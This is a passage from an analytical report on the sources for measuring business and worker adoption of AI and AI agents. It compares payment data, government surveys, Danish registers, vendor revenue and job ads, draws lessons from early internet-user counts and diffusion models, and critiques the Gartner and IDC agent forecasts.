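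Differences in firm size explain little of the gap. Ramp's September adoption rate was 50.0% for businesses with fewer than 25 employees, 62.5% for those with 25 to 99 and 65.7% for larger ones. Reweighting by size cannot bring the average below 50.0%, so size accounts for at most 6 of the 31 points. Even Ramp's smallest customers had a higher adoption rate than BTOS firms with at least 250 employees, whose rate was about 41% that autumn.

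Reweighting Ramp's data by industry wouldn't close the gap either, because the lowest rate Ramp lists, 33.0% for accommodation and food, is still above the BTOS average. In manufacturing, Allen's figures imply a BTOS rate of about 12% in late 2025, when Ramp's was about 47%. Weighting by size and industry together could lower Ramp's average further, since small restaurants may be well below 33%, but the drop would have to be large to match BTOS.

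That leaves differences between Ramp's customers and other businesses of the same size and industry. In a description of its data, Ramp calls its customers "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses" and says they do not reflect the average American business. Fewer than 10% are software start-ups, but a construction firm that adopts new software to manage its bills may well be quick to adopt AI too. If the BTOS rate were exactly right, AI users would have to be 3.9 times as likely as non-users to become Ramp customers. That is stronger selection than in the Facebook vaccine survey, where the ratio was 2.2, but it is possible for a company that sells modern financial software.

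A second set of payment records suggests that much of the gap between Ramp and the BTOS comes from selection. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, a looser test than Ramp's monthly one. Newer firms adopted fastest, yet only 10% of the 2025 cohort had done so after six months. JPMorganChase's businesses may be smaller than Ramp's, and the dates differ somewhat. Still, the two sets of payment records give very different results, so the gap between Ramp and the BTOS can't be explained simply by payments being accurate and surveys inaccurate.

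Ramp nevertheless labels its charts as the share of "U.S. businesses", and others repeat the label. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the St. Louis Fed's announcement that it had added the index to its public database, opens by stating that more than half of all businesses paid for AI. The titles of the data series are more precise and refer to "Ramp Businesses". Goldschlag argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that without proper reweighting, the index can't be informative even about national trends.

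Changes in Ramp's customer base support his point. The spring report covered more than 50,000 businesses, and the index now covers more than 85,000. If 64% of the 35,000 added businesses paid for AI, the overall rate would have risen from 50.4% to 55.9% even if no existing customer had started paying. Ramp could settle this by publishing the rate for businesses that were customers throughout. It has also changed its methods, and its rate for January 2023 rose from 6.6% in the spring report to 7.5% in the summer one.

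Goldschlag proposes matching records of AI purchases to government data, which could show which explanation is right. About 117,000 businesses answered the latest BTOS supplement. If Ramp's customers are 85,000 of the roughly six million US employers and responded at the same rate as the rest, about 1,700 of them would be in it. The Census Bureau could then check whether those paying for AI had reported using it. If nearly all had, the survey would be recording paid use well, and the gap would come mostly from who becomes a Ramp customer. If half had said no, the BTOS would be missing much of the paid use.

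### Free tools and personal accounts

Payment records also leave out people who use AI at work without a company account. In the March 2026 poll for Epoch AI, Ipsos asked 373 people who had used AI for work in the past week where their access came from. Half had used a personal subscription or no subscription, 33% had used a service from their employer, and 11% had used both.

Ramp's index counts a firm if it has even one AI subscription on a company card. It misses only firms where every user has a free or personal account, which are probably small in most cases, so it does not necessarily miss half of the firms that use AI. Google is a clear example of the problem. In the Ipsos poll, 21% of adults had used its Gemini assistant that week, while only 4.3% of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI that month. Ramp acknowledges that it probably undercounts businesses that get Gemini at no extra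 charge with Google's office software.

The index's rate is too high for the country because Ramp's customers are keener on AI than other businesses, and too low for those customers because it doesn't count free use. Ramp (2025) called the criticism about its customers "fair" and replied that the index misses free use. But the two errors need not be the same size, and the payment data don't show how large either is.

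### Looking for agents in spending data

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes a 2026 redesign that separated spending on coding agents from spending on subscriptions and on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for heavy use. The coding agent category measures agent use more closely than the headline rate does, although a firm that runs its own coding agent on purchased tokens would be counted in another category. Ramp also began to sort spending by department in November. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks the rise may come from customer service chatbots, which may or may not be agents.

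The most direct attempt to detect autonomous work, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), compares token use across the days of the week. Stevens reasons that agents working around the clock would spread token use evenly, so Sunday's share would approach one-seventh, or 14.3%. The actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

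The data support a weaker conclusion. Let a be the share of tokens that agents use around the clock, h the Sunday share of all other use, and s the Sunday share of the total. Then

s = a/7 + (1 − a) × h

With s at 6.3%, the result depends on h, the share of people's AI work done on Sundays. Nobody has measured h. If it is about 6.3%, as it is for card transactions, a is about zero. If h is 3%, a is 29%, and if h is zero, a is 44%. Card transactions are a doubtful guide to h because they include meals, travel and automatic renewals. The trend is also odd. If h had stayed at 3%, round-the-clock use would have fallen from 60% of tokens to 29% in under a year, so a change in the mix of customers or in weekend working seems a more likely cause.

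More importantly, many agents would follow the working week. An employee may give an agent a two-hour job on Tuesday afternoon, and an agent that answers customers' messages has less to do when fewer customers write. Neither would do much to raise Sunday's share. The Sunday figures are evidence against software factories that never stop, which some in the technology industry say already exist, but they can't show how many businesses use agents.

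### Danish registers

Denmark has the best records for checking who answers surveys. Statistics Denmark can send an invitation to every resident's digital mailbox and link each answer to tax-based records of jobs, pay and hours. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) used this system to survey workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could strongly affect, such as journalism, accounting and software development. About 18,000 workers completed the survey between November 2023 and January 2024, and 41% of them had used ChatGPT for work.

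The researchers checked that respondents resembled the population in age, sex, experience, earnings and wealth. They also randomised participation incentives, much as Bailey recommends, and found that their results held after allowing for workers' willingness to respond. This is some of the best evidence that a survey about AI need not attract mainly enthusiasts. But this was an official survey with random invitations, about a chatbot that almost everyone in these occupations had heard of, so there is little reason to expect the same of opt-in panels or surveys about agents.

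Linking the answers to registers also showed which workers used ChatGPT. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used it for work, and the gap was still 12 points among people with similar tasks at the same workplace. The rate fell by 7 points with each additional ten years of age. The Microsoft study of coding agents did not include sex or age, so demographic weights may correct more than that study suggests. The correction would still be modest. If a sample were 70% men in an occupation that is half men, a 16-point gap would raise the estimate by about 3 points.

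The second survey round in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), held in late 2024, invited 115,000 workers and received 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both tools and training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 28% used one daily. Where employers did none of these, about 40% had used one and 7% did so daily. Company purchase records would probably show none of this use at many of these workplaces.

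In Danish payroll records, chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change measurably compared with those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An analyst who inferred uptake from wages or hours would therefore have concluded that hardly anyone in Denmark was using chatbots. Government registers are useful for checking who is in a sample, but the technology appears in them directly only after it changes pay or employment.

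*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked surveys of Danish firms with at least five employees to the same registers. The response rate was 23.1% in 2023 and 18.9% in 2024. For a matching survey of people aged 18 to 64, it was 19.6% in the first year. The registers cover every firm, so the researchers could calculate propensity weights for the firms that answered.

| Average per firm | Respondents | Respondents, weighted | All firms |
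|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 90 | 38 | 36 |
| Revenue, million kroner | 375 | 146 | 135 |
| Workers with a university degree in science or technology | 9% | 8% | 7% |

The firms that answered were two and a half times as large as the average firm, and weighting removed nearly all of that difference. But the registers don't record how digital a firm is, which is probably the trait most closely related to AI use. The survey's index of this averaged 12.45 among respondents and 11.71 after weighting. The published comparison also gives 12.45 for all firms, but only surveyed firms could have supplied the answers, so that figure can't serve as an independent check.

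Pulito and colleagues found that workers' reports of AI use closely matched firms' reports, which makes it less likely that managers invented or overlooked AI use. But about four in five of those invited to each survey did not complete it, so both could overrepresent people interested in the subject. About half of the surveyed firms reported using generative AI in 2024. The official European survey, which the paper also cites, put use of any kind of AI among Danish firms at 42% a year later. Different questions and firm sizes may explain the difference, but it suggests that linking a survey to a register is not enough to settle its accuracy.

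### Revenue and a few very heavy users

AI companies' accounts seem to offer a check that no survey can, because a customer who pays has certainly bought something. Audited revenue is also much harder to exaggerate than a claim in a press release. But to get from revenue to a number of customers, an analyst needs two other quantities:

revenue = paying customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

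Prices and usage per customer can both change quickly. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, businesses using Ramp's tool for managing token spending spent 8.9% more on tokens and used 37.1% more of them. If a vendor's price halves and each customer uses four times as much, revenue doubles without any new customers.

Use per customer is also very uneven. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. In October, the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. Suppose one of 100 customers pays $80 and the other 99 pay $20 in total. If the large customer doubles its spending, revenue grows by 80% with no change in uptake. Adding another 99 small customers would nearly double the number of customers but raise revenue by only 20%.

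The same pattern appears in payments to sellers. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe. Their combined revenue rose by 103% in the year to 8 November 2026, but revenue at the median business rose by 41%. Unlike Ramp's index, Stripe's data can include people who pay with their own cards, but the data don't show how many buyers there are. Tedeschi says the index can't replace audited accounts.

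OpenAI's staff are extremely heavy users of AI. The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about what the median paying firm in Ramp's data would spend on 3,000 employees. Epoch AI's list of studies, *AI adoption and use*, includes a finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued in a similar way, has recently doubled roughly every month. Six months at that rate would multiply spending by 64, even if the number of researchers stayed the same. These figures are not evidence that agents are spreading to other workplaces.

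Figures for such heavy users are also unstable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205, and warned that late transactions could change the result. Ramp's dashboard now gives $8,568 for August, which is 19% more than the first estimate and higher than the July figure used in the original comparison.

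### Paid seats and active use

Software companies often report seats, the number of people whose employer or school has bought them access. The Ipsos poll shows that this number can overstate or understate use.

| Share of US adults, March 2026 | Have access to a paid subscription | Used the service in the past week, paid or free |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 7% | 31% |

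Even if every Copilot user had a paid seat, more than a quarter of the people with seats did not use it that week. The real share was probably higher, since 23% of Copilot users had seen its answers while searching with Bing or Edge, which doesn't require a subscription. Some respondents may also have confused Copilot with Microsoft's ordinary office subscription. Counting paid subscriptions would instead understate ChatGPT use, because at least three-quarters of the people who used it had no paid access. In the Danish survey in late 2023, 29% of workers had used ChatGPT for work in the past two weeks, but 7% had a paid Plus subscription.

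Agents could follow either pattern. A company that adds an agent to its office software for every employee creates thousands of seats at once, many of which nobody will use. But if a free chatbot gains the ability to carry out tasks on its own, millions of people could start using an agent without a new seat or payment appearing in any record.

### Job advertisements

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts a firm as an AI adopter if at least one of its job ads mentions AI. By November 2025, 5.7% of US firms on the site met this test, about a third of the BTOS rate at the time. Almost 90% of the job ads that mentioned AI came from 1% of firms.

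Job advertisements leave out firms that aren't hiring and firms that buy AI tools for their existing staff. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements capture the use of general tools such as chatbots, which need no specialist. Advertisements are also likely to miss an agent that comes with a firm's accounting software. But an advertisement may mention AI because the firm sells it, or because the recruiter wants to sound modern.

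The test is also more likely to count a firm as an adopter if it advertises often. If each advertisement had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm with five advertisements would have a 5% chance of being counted, and a firm with 500 would have a 99% chance. Indeed found that about half of the top 1% of firms by number of advertisements were adopters, compared with 1.3% of the bottom third. Large firms do adopt AI more often, as the BTOS also shows, but some of the difference in Indeed's figures would exist even if they didn't.

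### What people report and what software logs

If researchers had survey answers and logs for the same people, they could also check whether people report their own use accurately. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) collected studies that made this comparison for other digital media, such as phones and social networks. The average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so reported use explained only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

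The result doesn't transfer directly to AI. Most of those studies asked how much people used a device, which is harder to recall than whether they used a chatbot last week. Workers in the Danish survey gave similar answers when Humlum and Vestergaard asked again two weeks later, although some could have misunderstood the question both times. Agents add another difficulty, because a person may not know how long an agent worked.

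Epoch AI has data that could help test this for chatbots. It obtained ChatGPT histories from 5,000 members of YouGov's panel, covering December 2022 to December 2025. Comparing these histories with what the same people say about their use could show how accurately current users report it. The data can't show how many people use ChatGPT or how many have stopped, because they include only panelists who used it in 2026 and agreed to share their histories.

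### Likely errors in each source

The table covers the records above and the surveys and logs from earlier sections. "Too high" means that the source's usual figure, taken as the share of people or firms using agents, is probably an overestimate.

| Source | Likely error for agents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random-sample poll that names agents (Ipsos) | Somewhat too high | A few careless answers matter when users are rare |
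| BTOS | Too high | It counts AI of any kind, though some firms overlook AI built into other software |
| Opt-in panels | Too high | Members spend more time online, and some say yes to everything |
| Polls of executives | Too high | They favour large, interested firms and often define agents loosely |
| Vendor logs | Either way | They miss rival products and count accounts, not people |
| Traces in public code | Either way | Agents may leave no signature, and an instruction file doesn't prove use |
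| Business payments (Ramp) | Too high | Customers are keen on technology, and any paid AI counts |
| Sunday share of tokens (Stevens) | Too low | Many agents work when employees do |
| Danish surveys linked to registers | Too high for their date | They measure chatbots and other AI, and end in 2024 |
| Growth in vendors' revenue | Too high as a measure of growth in users | A few customers account for most spending |
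| Paid seats | Either way | Many seats go unused, and many users have no seat |
| Job advertisements (Indeed Hiring Lab) | Either way | They include other AI work but miss firms that buy agents without hiring |

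## How early estimates of past technologies compared with later counts

No full count of agent users exists yet, so nobody can say which of today's sources is most accurate. For some older technologies, researchers later revised the first estimates or produced better ones. Comparing the early and later estimates shows how large the early errors were and where they came from.

### Counting internet users in 1995

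In August 1995, Nielsen Media Research, which produced America's television ratings, conducted a random telephone survey of more than 4,200 households in the United States and Canada for CommerceNet, a consortium of firms interested in online commerce. Time's *Nielsen Rates the Net* reported that 24 million people, or 11% of those aged 16 and over, had used the internet in the past three months. A week earlier, the publisher O'Reilly had estimated that fewer than 10 million American adults had access. *Random Internet Notes*, a collection of press reports from those years, gives O'Reilly's count as 5.8 million internet users plus 3.9 million users of commercial online services.

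Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt University professor who had helped design the Nielsen survey, publicly rejected its results in December. The following April, she and two colleagues published new estimates from the same interviews, and Nielsen revised its own. *In a Recount, Cyber Census Still Confounds* (Lewis, 1996) gives the competing figures for American adults.

| Millions of US adults, August 1995 | Nielsen, first estimate | Hoffman's team | Nielsen, revised |
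|---|---|---|---|
| Used the internet | 22 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Used the web | 16.9 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| Had bought something on the web | 1.97 | 1.51 | 1.9 |

The argument was mostly about weighting. Nielsen revised its weights to emphasize age more and income somewhat less, which cut its count of internet users by 12%. The Hoffman team's analysis cut the original count by 25%, and the count of web users by 32%. Among the roughly 200 million Americans aged 16 or over, 11% used the internet by Nielsen's first estimate and 8.2% by the team's. If the lower figure is right, Nielsen's first weights left internet users about 1.4 times as likely as other people to be represented in the sample. That would be a substantial error for a random survey, yet one outside expert still called this one probably the best of its kind. Hoffman had also raised her own estimate since December, when she put the total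 for the United States and Canada below 10 million.

The definition of a user could change the count even more than the weights. *Internet and Web Use in the U.S.* (Hoffman, Kalsbeek and Novak, 1996) estimated that 28.8 million people had access to the internet, of whom 16.4 million used it, as listed in *The Internet Explosion*. A survey from the same summer by the Times Mirror Center, the forerunner of Pew Research Center, found that 25 million Americans ever went online from home, work or school. Only 12 million of them reached a commercial service or the internet, and 5 million used the web. The published totals don't show how much of the 5.6 million difference between Nielsen and Hoffman's team came from weights and how much from decisions about who counted as a user.

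The estimates for 1995 cannot be checked against an official count, because the U.S. Census Bureau did not collect data on internet access until 1997. In October of that year it found 57 million users aged 3 and over, according to ClickZ's *Computer, Internet Use Up Among Americans*. A month earlier, Nielsen had counted 58 million users aged 16 and over in the United States and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Canada Net Users Up to 79 Million, Study Finds*. About 52 million of these would have been American if the split between the countries was the same as in 1998. If roughly 10 million of the Census Bureau's users were under 16, its count for those aged 16 and over was about 47 million, and Nielsen's was about a tenth higher. On these assumptions, the commercial and official counts were fairly close by 1997.

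By 1998, Nielsen had revised its 1995 total for the two countries from 24 million to 18 million. The total reached 58 million two years later, so the correction raises the estimated growth rate from about 55% to about 80% a year. At 80% a year, the number of users grows by a third in six months, so the total would have reached the original 24 million about six months after the 1995 count.

Slow publication could do as much damage. *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger, 1999), the Census Bureau's report on October 1997, came out in September 1999. By then, private researchers believed that about 83 million American adults were online, according to *Playing Internet Catch-Up* in Diverse: Issues in Higher Education. A forecaster who waited for the official figure would have underestimated current use by more than Nielsen's first estimate had overestimated it.

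### Opt-in surveys of web users

The Graphics, Visualization and Usability Center (GVU) at Georgia Tech ran opt-in surveys on the web from January 1994. It advertised them on popular sites, in newsgroups and in the press, and 23,300 people answered the fourth one in October 1995. In *Emerging Trends in the WWW User Population*, Pitkow and Kehoe (1996) compared GVU's results with those of the new random-sample surveys and found few differences in sex, age or income. They called this "surprising and encouraging" in *Surveying the Territory* (Kehoe and Pitkow, 1996).

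However, the surveys differed in how often people went online and how skilled they were. In the fourth GVU survey, 78% of respondents used their web browser daily. In the Nielsen survey, 31% of internet users went online at least once a day. The two groups are not quite the same, because some internet users only sent e-mail. If they were the same, daily users would have been about eight times as likely as others to end up in the GVU sample. In 63,000 responses to a survey form on Yahoo, web users reported spending an average of 20 hours a week online, compared with about five and a half hours for internet users in the Nielsen survey.

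Pitkow and Kehoe concluded that frequency of use did not seem to distinguish one group of web users from another. That conclusion doesn't follow from the match on demographic traits, just as the RPS's match with official data on jobs and incomes doesn't show that it has the right share of AI users. Researchers could learn from the GVU surveys what experienced users did on the web, but not how much time the typical user spent there.

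The surveys couldn't show how many users there were either, since everyone who answered was one. But in June 1997, newspapers cited GVU's results as evidence that growth had slowed to below 5% and that about 30 million people were online. Hoffman replied in *internet use leveling off from Edupage* (1997) that the survey was unrepresentative and could not estimate the number of users. Another reader pointed out that only the mix of users by age and sex had become steadier, and that the 30 million came from a different survey. Four months later, the Census Bureau counted 57 million users.

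Nielsen's repeat survey in spring 1996 shows how quickly early users stop being typical. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Net May Snare Us All*, the share of people who used the internet rose from 10% to 17% in about eight months. Computer professionals fell from 23% to 11% of users, and people with degrees from 56% to 39%. The figures also imply that computer professionals who used the internet fell from 2.3% to 1.9% of everyone polled, even though internet use was growing quickly. Chance may explain some of this drop, but the first sample probably included too many computer professionals.

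### AI before chatbots

The Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey went to about 850,000 firms and asked about technology use in 2017. Kristina McElheran and her co-authors counted a firm as a user if it used any of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles. Under 6% of firms qualified, but they employed 18% of workers. Over 50% of firms with more than 5,000 employees did.

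Polls of executives gave higher figures. In 2017, McKinsey reported that 20% of 3,000 executives who were aware of AI used it at scale or in a core part of their business. In 2018 it asked whether companies had embedded at least one AI capability in their business processes, and 47% said yes. The 20% may be close to the ABS's employment-weighted 18% only by accident, because polling only executives who knew about AI would have raised McKinsey's figure, and asking only about core or large-scale use would have lowered it.

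The 47% differs from the ABS rate partly because the two cover firms of different sizes and define AI use differently. A Census Bureau survey of about 30,000 manufacturing plants gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the plants used AI in any form in 2021, but only 13% did under a narrower definition similar to the ABS's. The broader definition gives a rate about 1.8 times as high, and the table applies that factor to the ABS rate.

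| Step | Rate | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, each firm counts once | 6% | – |
| ABS, each firm counts by its employees | 18% | 12 points |
| Same, with a broader definition of AI | about 32% | 14 points |
| McKinsey, 2018 | 47% | 15 points |

On these assumptions, selection and other differences, such as a year's growth and McKinsey's respondents in other countries, account for about 15 of the 41 points. If selection explained all 15, companies with AI would have been about 1.9 times as likely as others to be in the poll. The calculation is rough because the factor of 1.8 comes from factories and a later year. Firm size alone could explain the 47% only if about nine in ten respondents worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees.

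The gap widened after chatbots spread. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites Martin Baily and three co-authors, who compared a rate of about 9% in the BTOS with 72% in a McKinsey poll. They attributed the difference to firm size, because the BTOS is a representative sample made up mostly of small firms and McKinsey's convenience sample has too many large ones.

Firm size can't account for most of this gap. Even in 2026, with the broader question, only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so a poll of only such firms would still have fallen 35 points short of 72%. For selection to explain all of that shortfall, AI users would have to be 4.4 times as likely as non-users to answer McKinsey. It is more likely that differences in the questions explain some of it.

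Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, suggest that the mix of industries also matters. They examined McKinsey's 2023 poll, in which 55% of respondents said their organisations used AI. Technology, media and telecoms supplied about 15% of the respondents, while the matching sector has 2.6% of US employment. Construction, with 5.6% of employment and little AI use, did not seem to be included. But even in the information sector, only 22% of workers were at firms that used AI in the BTOS of that winter, so reweighting the BTOS by industry could not have produced 55%.

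The ABS studies left out firms that didn't know whether they used AI, which also affects comparisons with the BTOS. Leaving these firms out of the BTOS would have raised its February 2024 rate from 5.4% to 6.0%. The effect is larger when firms are weighted by number of employees, because firms that didn't know had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 at firms that used AI.

### Plans that faded and an estimate that held up

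Reported interest in a technology does not always lead to use. In PwC's *Global Blockchain Survey* (2018), 84% of 600 executives said their organisations were involved with blockchain, a kind of shared database that no single party controls. This included 20% who said they were only researching it and 15% who said they had a live project. In the same year, the research firm Gartner found that 1% of chief information officers reported any adoption and 8% were experimenting or planning to start soon. Gartner's poll covered technology plans in general, so people interested in blockchain had little more reason than others to answer it.

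If Gartner's 1% was right and both polls measured the same kind of use, organisations with live projects would have been 17 times as likely as others to appear in PwC's survey. Differences in definition and company size probably explain part of the gap between the polls. Later events fit the lower figure better. In November 2022, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced the end of TradeLens, their blockchain system for tracking freight, and the Australian Securities Exchange abandoned the blockchain design for its new settlement system.

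Official statisticians can also misjudge which technologies will spread. The Census Bureau added a question about self-checkout to its 2017 Economic Census because it expected the machines to become common. Dinlersoz and colleagues call this a cautionary example, since some supermarket chains removed the machines and Amazon opened shops that needed no checkout.

Firms were also too optimistic about their short-term use of AI. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms in the BTOS used AI and 6.3% expected to be using it within six months. By the end of February 2024, the rate was 5.4%, about two-thirds of the expected increase. Among firms that already used AI that winter, 14.5% expected not to be using it six months later. AI use later grew a great deal, so the shortfall was a poor guide to the longer trend.

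For remote work, fast estimates from an unusual sample proved accurate. For *COVID-19 and Remote Work* (2020), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed about 50,000 people through Google Consumer Surveys in April and May 2020. Of those employed before the pandemic, 35.2% had switched from commuting to working at home. In its May household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 35.4% of employed people had teleworked because of the pandemic in the previous four weeks. The two percentages cover slightly different groups, but their close agreement suggests that selection had little effect. If people who had switched had been 1.4 times as likely as others to answer, the Google survey would have shown about 43%.

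The subject of the survey probably helped. Google showed short questions to people who were trying to read something else online, so few of them took part because they cared about remote work. Respondents also knew whether they had stopped commuting. A voluntary poll advertised as being about AI agents attracts people who care about the subject, and they have to decide for themselves what an agent is.

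### Why accurate early data still give poor ceilings

Suppose a survey measures agent use perfectly every year. A forecaster still needs to know how far uptake will eventually rise, and the early years contain very little information about that. The model that forecasters most often use for this purpose comes from Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). If N is the number of people who have adopted so far, then

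new adopters per year = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

Here m is the number of people who will ever adopt, so m − N is the number who have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which these remaining people adopt without being influenced by earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. In 1990, Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann reviewed 213 applications of the model and found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With these values, adoption is fastest after about six years.

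Multiplying out the brackets shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate:

new adopters per year = pm + (q − p) × N − (q/m) × N²

Only the last term slows growth, and it is tiny while N is small. The first two terms depend on the product pm and the difference q − p. Many combinations of p, q and m give the same values for both. The table shows two such combinations, with uptake as a percentage of the population.

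| Year | Ceiling of 80% (p = 0.005, q = 0.5) | Ceiling of 30% (p = 0.0125, q = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 26% |
| 15 | 76% | 30% |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.12 percentage points in the first five years, but one ends more than twice as high as the other. A random sample of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about one point at this level of use, which is too large to distinguish the curves during those years. Reducing the margin to 0.12 points would require well over 100,000 people.

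In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed that the resulting errors tend to go in one direction. They examined data on twelve innovations and simulated data with a known true ceiling. When they fitted the model by the usual method, nonlinear least squares, the estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. As they added later years, the estimated ceiling tended to rise and q to fall. The simulations had fixed parameters, so the changes there came from the estimation and not from the market. They blamed data that contained too little information for the complexity of the model.

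A forecaster who fits the model to a few years of data on agent use is therefore likely to conclude that adoption is near its limit, whatever its current level. Another year of data would then raise the estimated limit. This error could have been large for internet use. About one in five Americans was online in 1997, and 54% were by September 2001, according to the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA.

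The ceiling can also move, because early data reflect demand for the product as it was then. Some early internet users complained of online bills of $100 a week, but by late 1996 phone companies were offering unlimited access for $19.95 a month. In early 2024, 81% of firms that did not plan to use AI told the Census Bureau that it was not applicable to their business. Counting those firms as permanent non-users would have put the ceiling for business AI far too low. By October 2026, 24.6% of businesses used AI, although a broader survey question accounts for some of that rise.

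### How far the comparisons reach

One way around the problem is to borrow p and q from an older technology and estimate the ceiling separately. This works only if the new technology spreads in a similar way. Most people who wanted to use the internet at home in the 1990s had to buy a computer and a modem. In 1997, 37% of American households had a computer and 18% had internet access. By 2000, 51% had a computer and 42% had internet access. Much of the growth in access therefore came from households that already owned a computer, but the rest had to buy one first.

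Most offices need no new wiring or machines to use agents, and a company can switch them on for thousands of employees with one purchase. Remote work in 2020 may be a closer comparison in this respect, since many people already had the laptops and connections they needed, and governments and employers moved about a third of workers home within weeks. Unlike those workers, who had little choice, employees can ignore an agent their company has switched on.

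The Bass model poorly describes a jump in adoption caused by a single purchase, because it treats adoption as many separate decisions, each influenced by the number of earlier adopters, and so produces a smooth curve. The basic model also doesn't account for people who stop using a technology. Nielsen's repeat survey found that 11% of the people who used the internet in August 1995 had gone offline by the following spring.

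The internet comparison is more useful for showing the gap between having a tool and using it. In the 1995 Times Mirror survey, 18 million households had a computer with a modem, but nobody used the modem in 8 million of them. These households had already paid for the equipment, so their position was roughly that of an employee whose office software now includes an agent. If agents spread through bulk purchases, the number of people with access could jump with each purchase while the number who delegate work to agents grows much more slowly.

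## What forecasts of autonomous deployment inherit from these data

Forecasters use uptake figures as a starting level, as a growth rate, or as a record of what firms plan to do. When a technology is rare and its use doubles every year, a starting level that is double the true one makes every forecast date about a year too early. An error in the growth rate has little effect at first, but the effect grows with each year of the forecast. Forecasts based on stated plans are accurate only if firms later carry out those plans.

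### Gartner's forecasts and its webinar poll

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. It also predicted that by 2028 agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024, and that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI, up from less than 1%.

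Gartner published these forecasts with a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a webinar in January 2025. In the poll, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% reported no investment, and 31% were waiting or unsure. People who attend a Gartner webinar are probably keener on new technology than most, and some will have worked for the same organisation. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, so some of the investment reported by the 61% may have gone to relabelled chatbots.

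Gartner does not say that it derived the forecasts from the poll, and it could not have done so from these answers alone. The poll counts people whose organisations have spent money, while the forecasts are about shares of projects, decisions and applications. The forecast that agents will make 15% of work decisions in 2028 is hard to check because nobody counts those decisions. Agents could reach that share if half of all workers each handed over 30% of their decisions, or if a few automated systems made a great many small ones, and these outcomes would be very different for employers. The forecast for applications is easier to check, but it concerns availability, so an application with an agent counts even if no customer switches the agent on.

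### IDC's billion agents

In *Agent Adoption* (2025), the market research firm IDC projects over 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. That implies about 25 million agents in 2025, with the number multiplying by about 2.5 each year.

An error in the starting level matters less than an error in the growth rate. At that pace, if there were really half as many agents in 2025, the total would reach 1 billion only nine months later. If the number doubled each year instead, there would be 400 million agents in 2029.

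IDC reports that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had put agents into production. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) shows the same forecast beside IDC's surveys, each of about 1,000 enterprises. Neither publication explains how IDC's model uses the survey answers. To get from a share of enterprises to a number of agents, IDC needs the average number of agents per enterprise, which it cannot learn by asking whether a company uses agents.

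IDC also expects the billion agents to perform 217 billion actions a day and consume 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls", or about 17 per action. Seventeen tokens are roughly a dozen words, too few for an agent to read even a short e-mail. A single call to a model could involve many more tokens, but IDC combines the two units, so outsiders can't tell what the total means.

IDC had earlier forecast 1.3 billion agents by 2028, in a May 2025 document that Microsoft sponsored and quoted in a presentation (Microsoft, 2025). The newer forecast implies about 400 million in 2028 if growth is steady. Either IDC's expectations fell by more than two-thirds in seven months or it changed what it counts as an agent. Either way, the gap between the forecasts is larger than most of the sampling errors that survey researchers argue about.

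### Forecasting questions and the surveys that settle them

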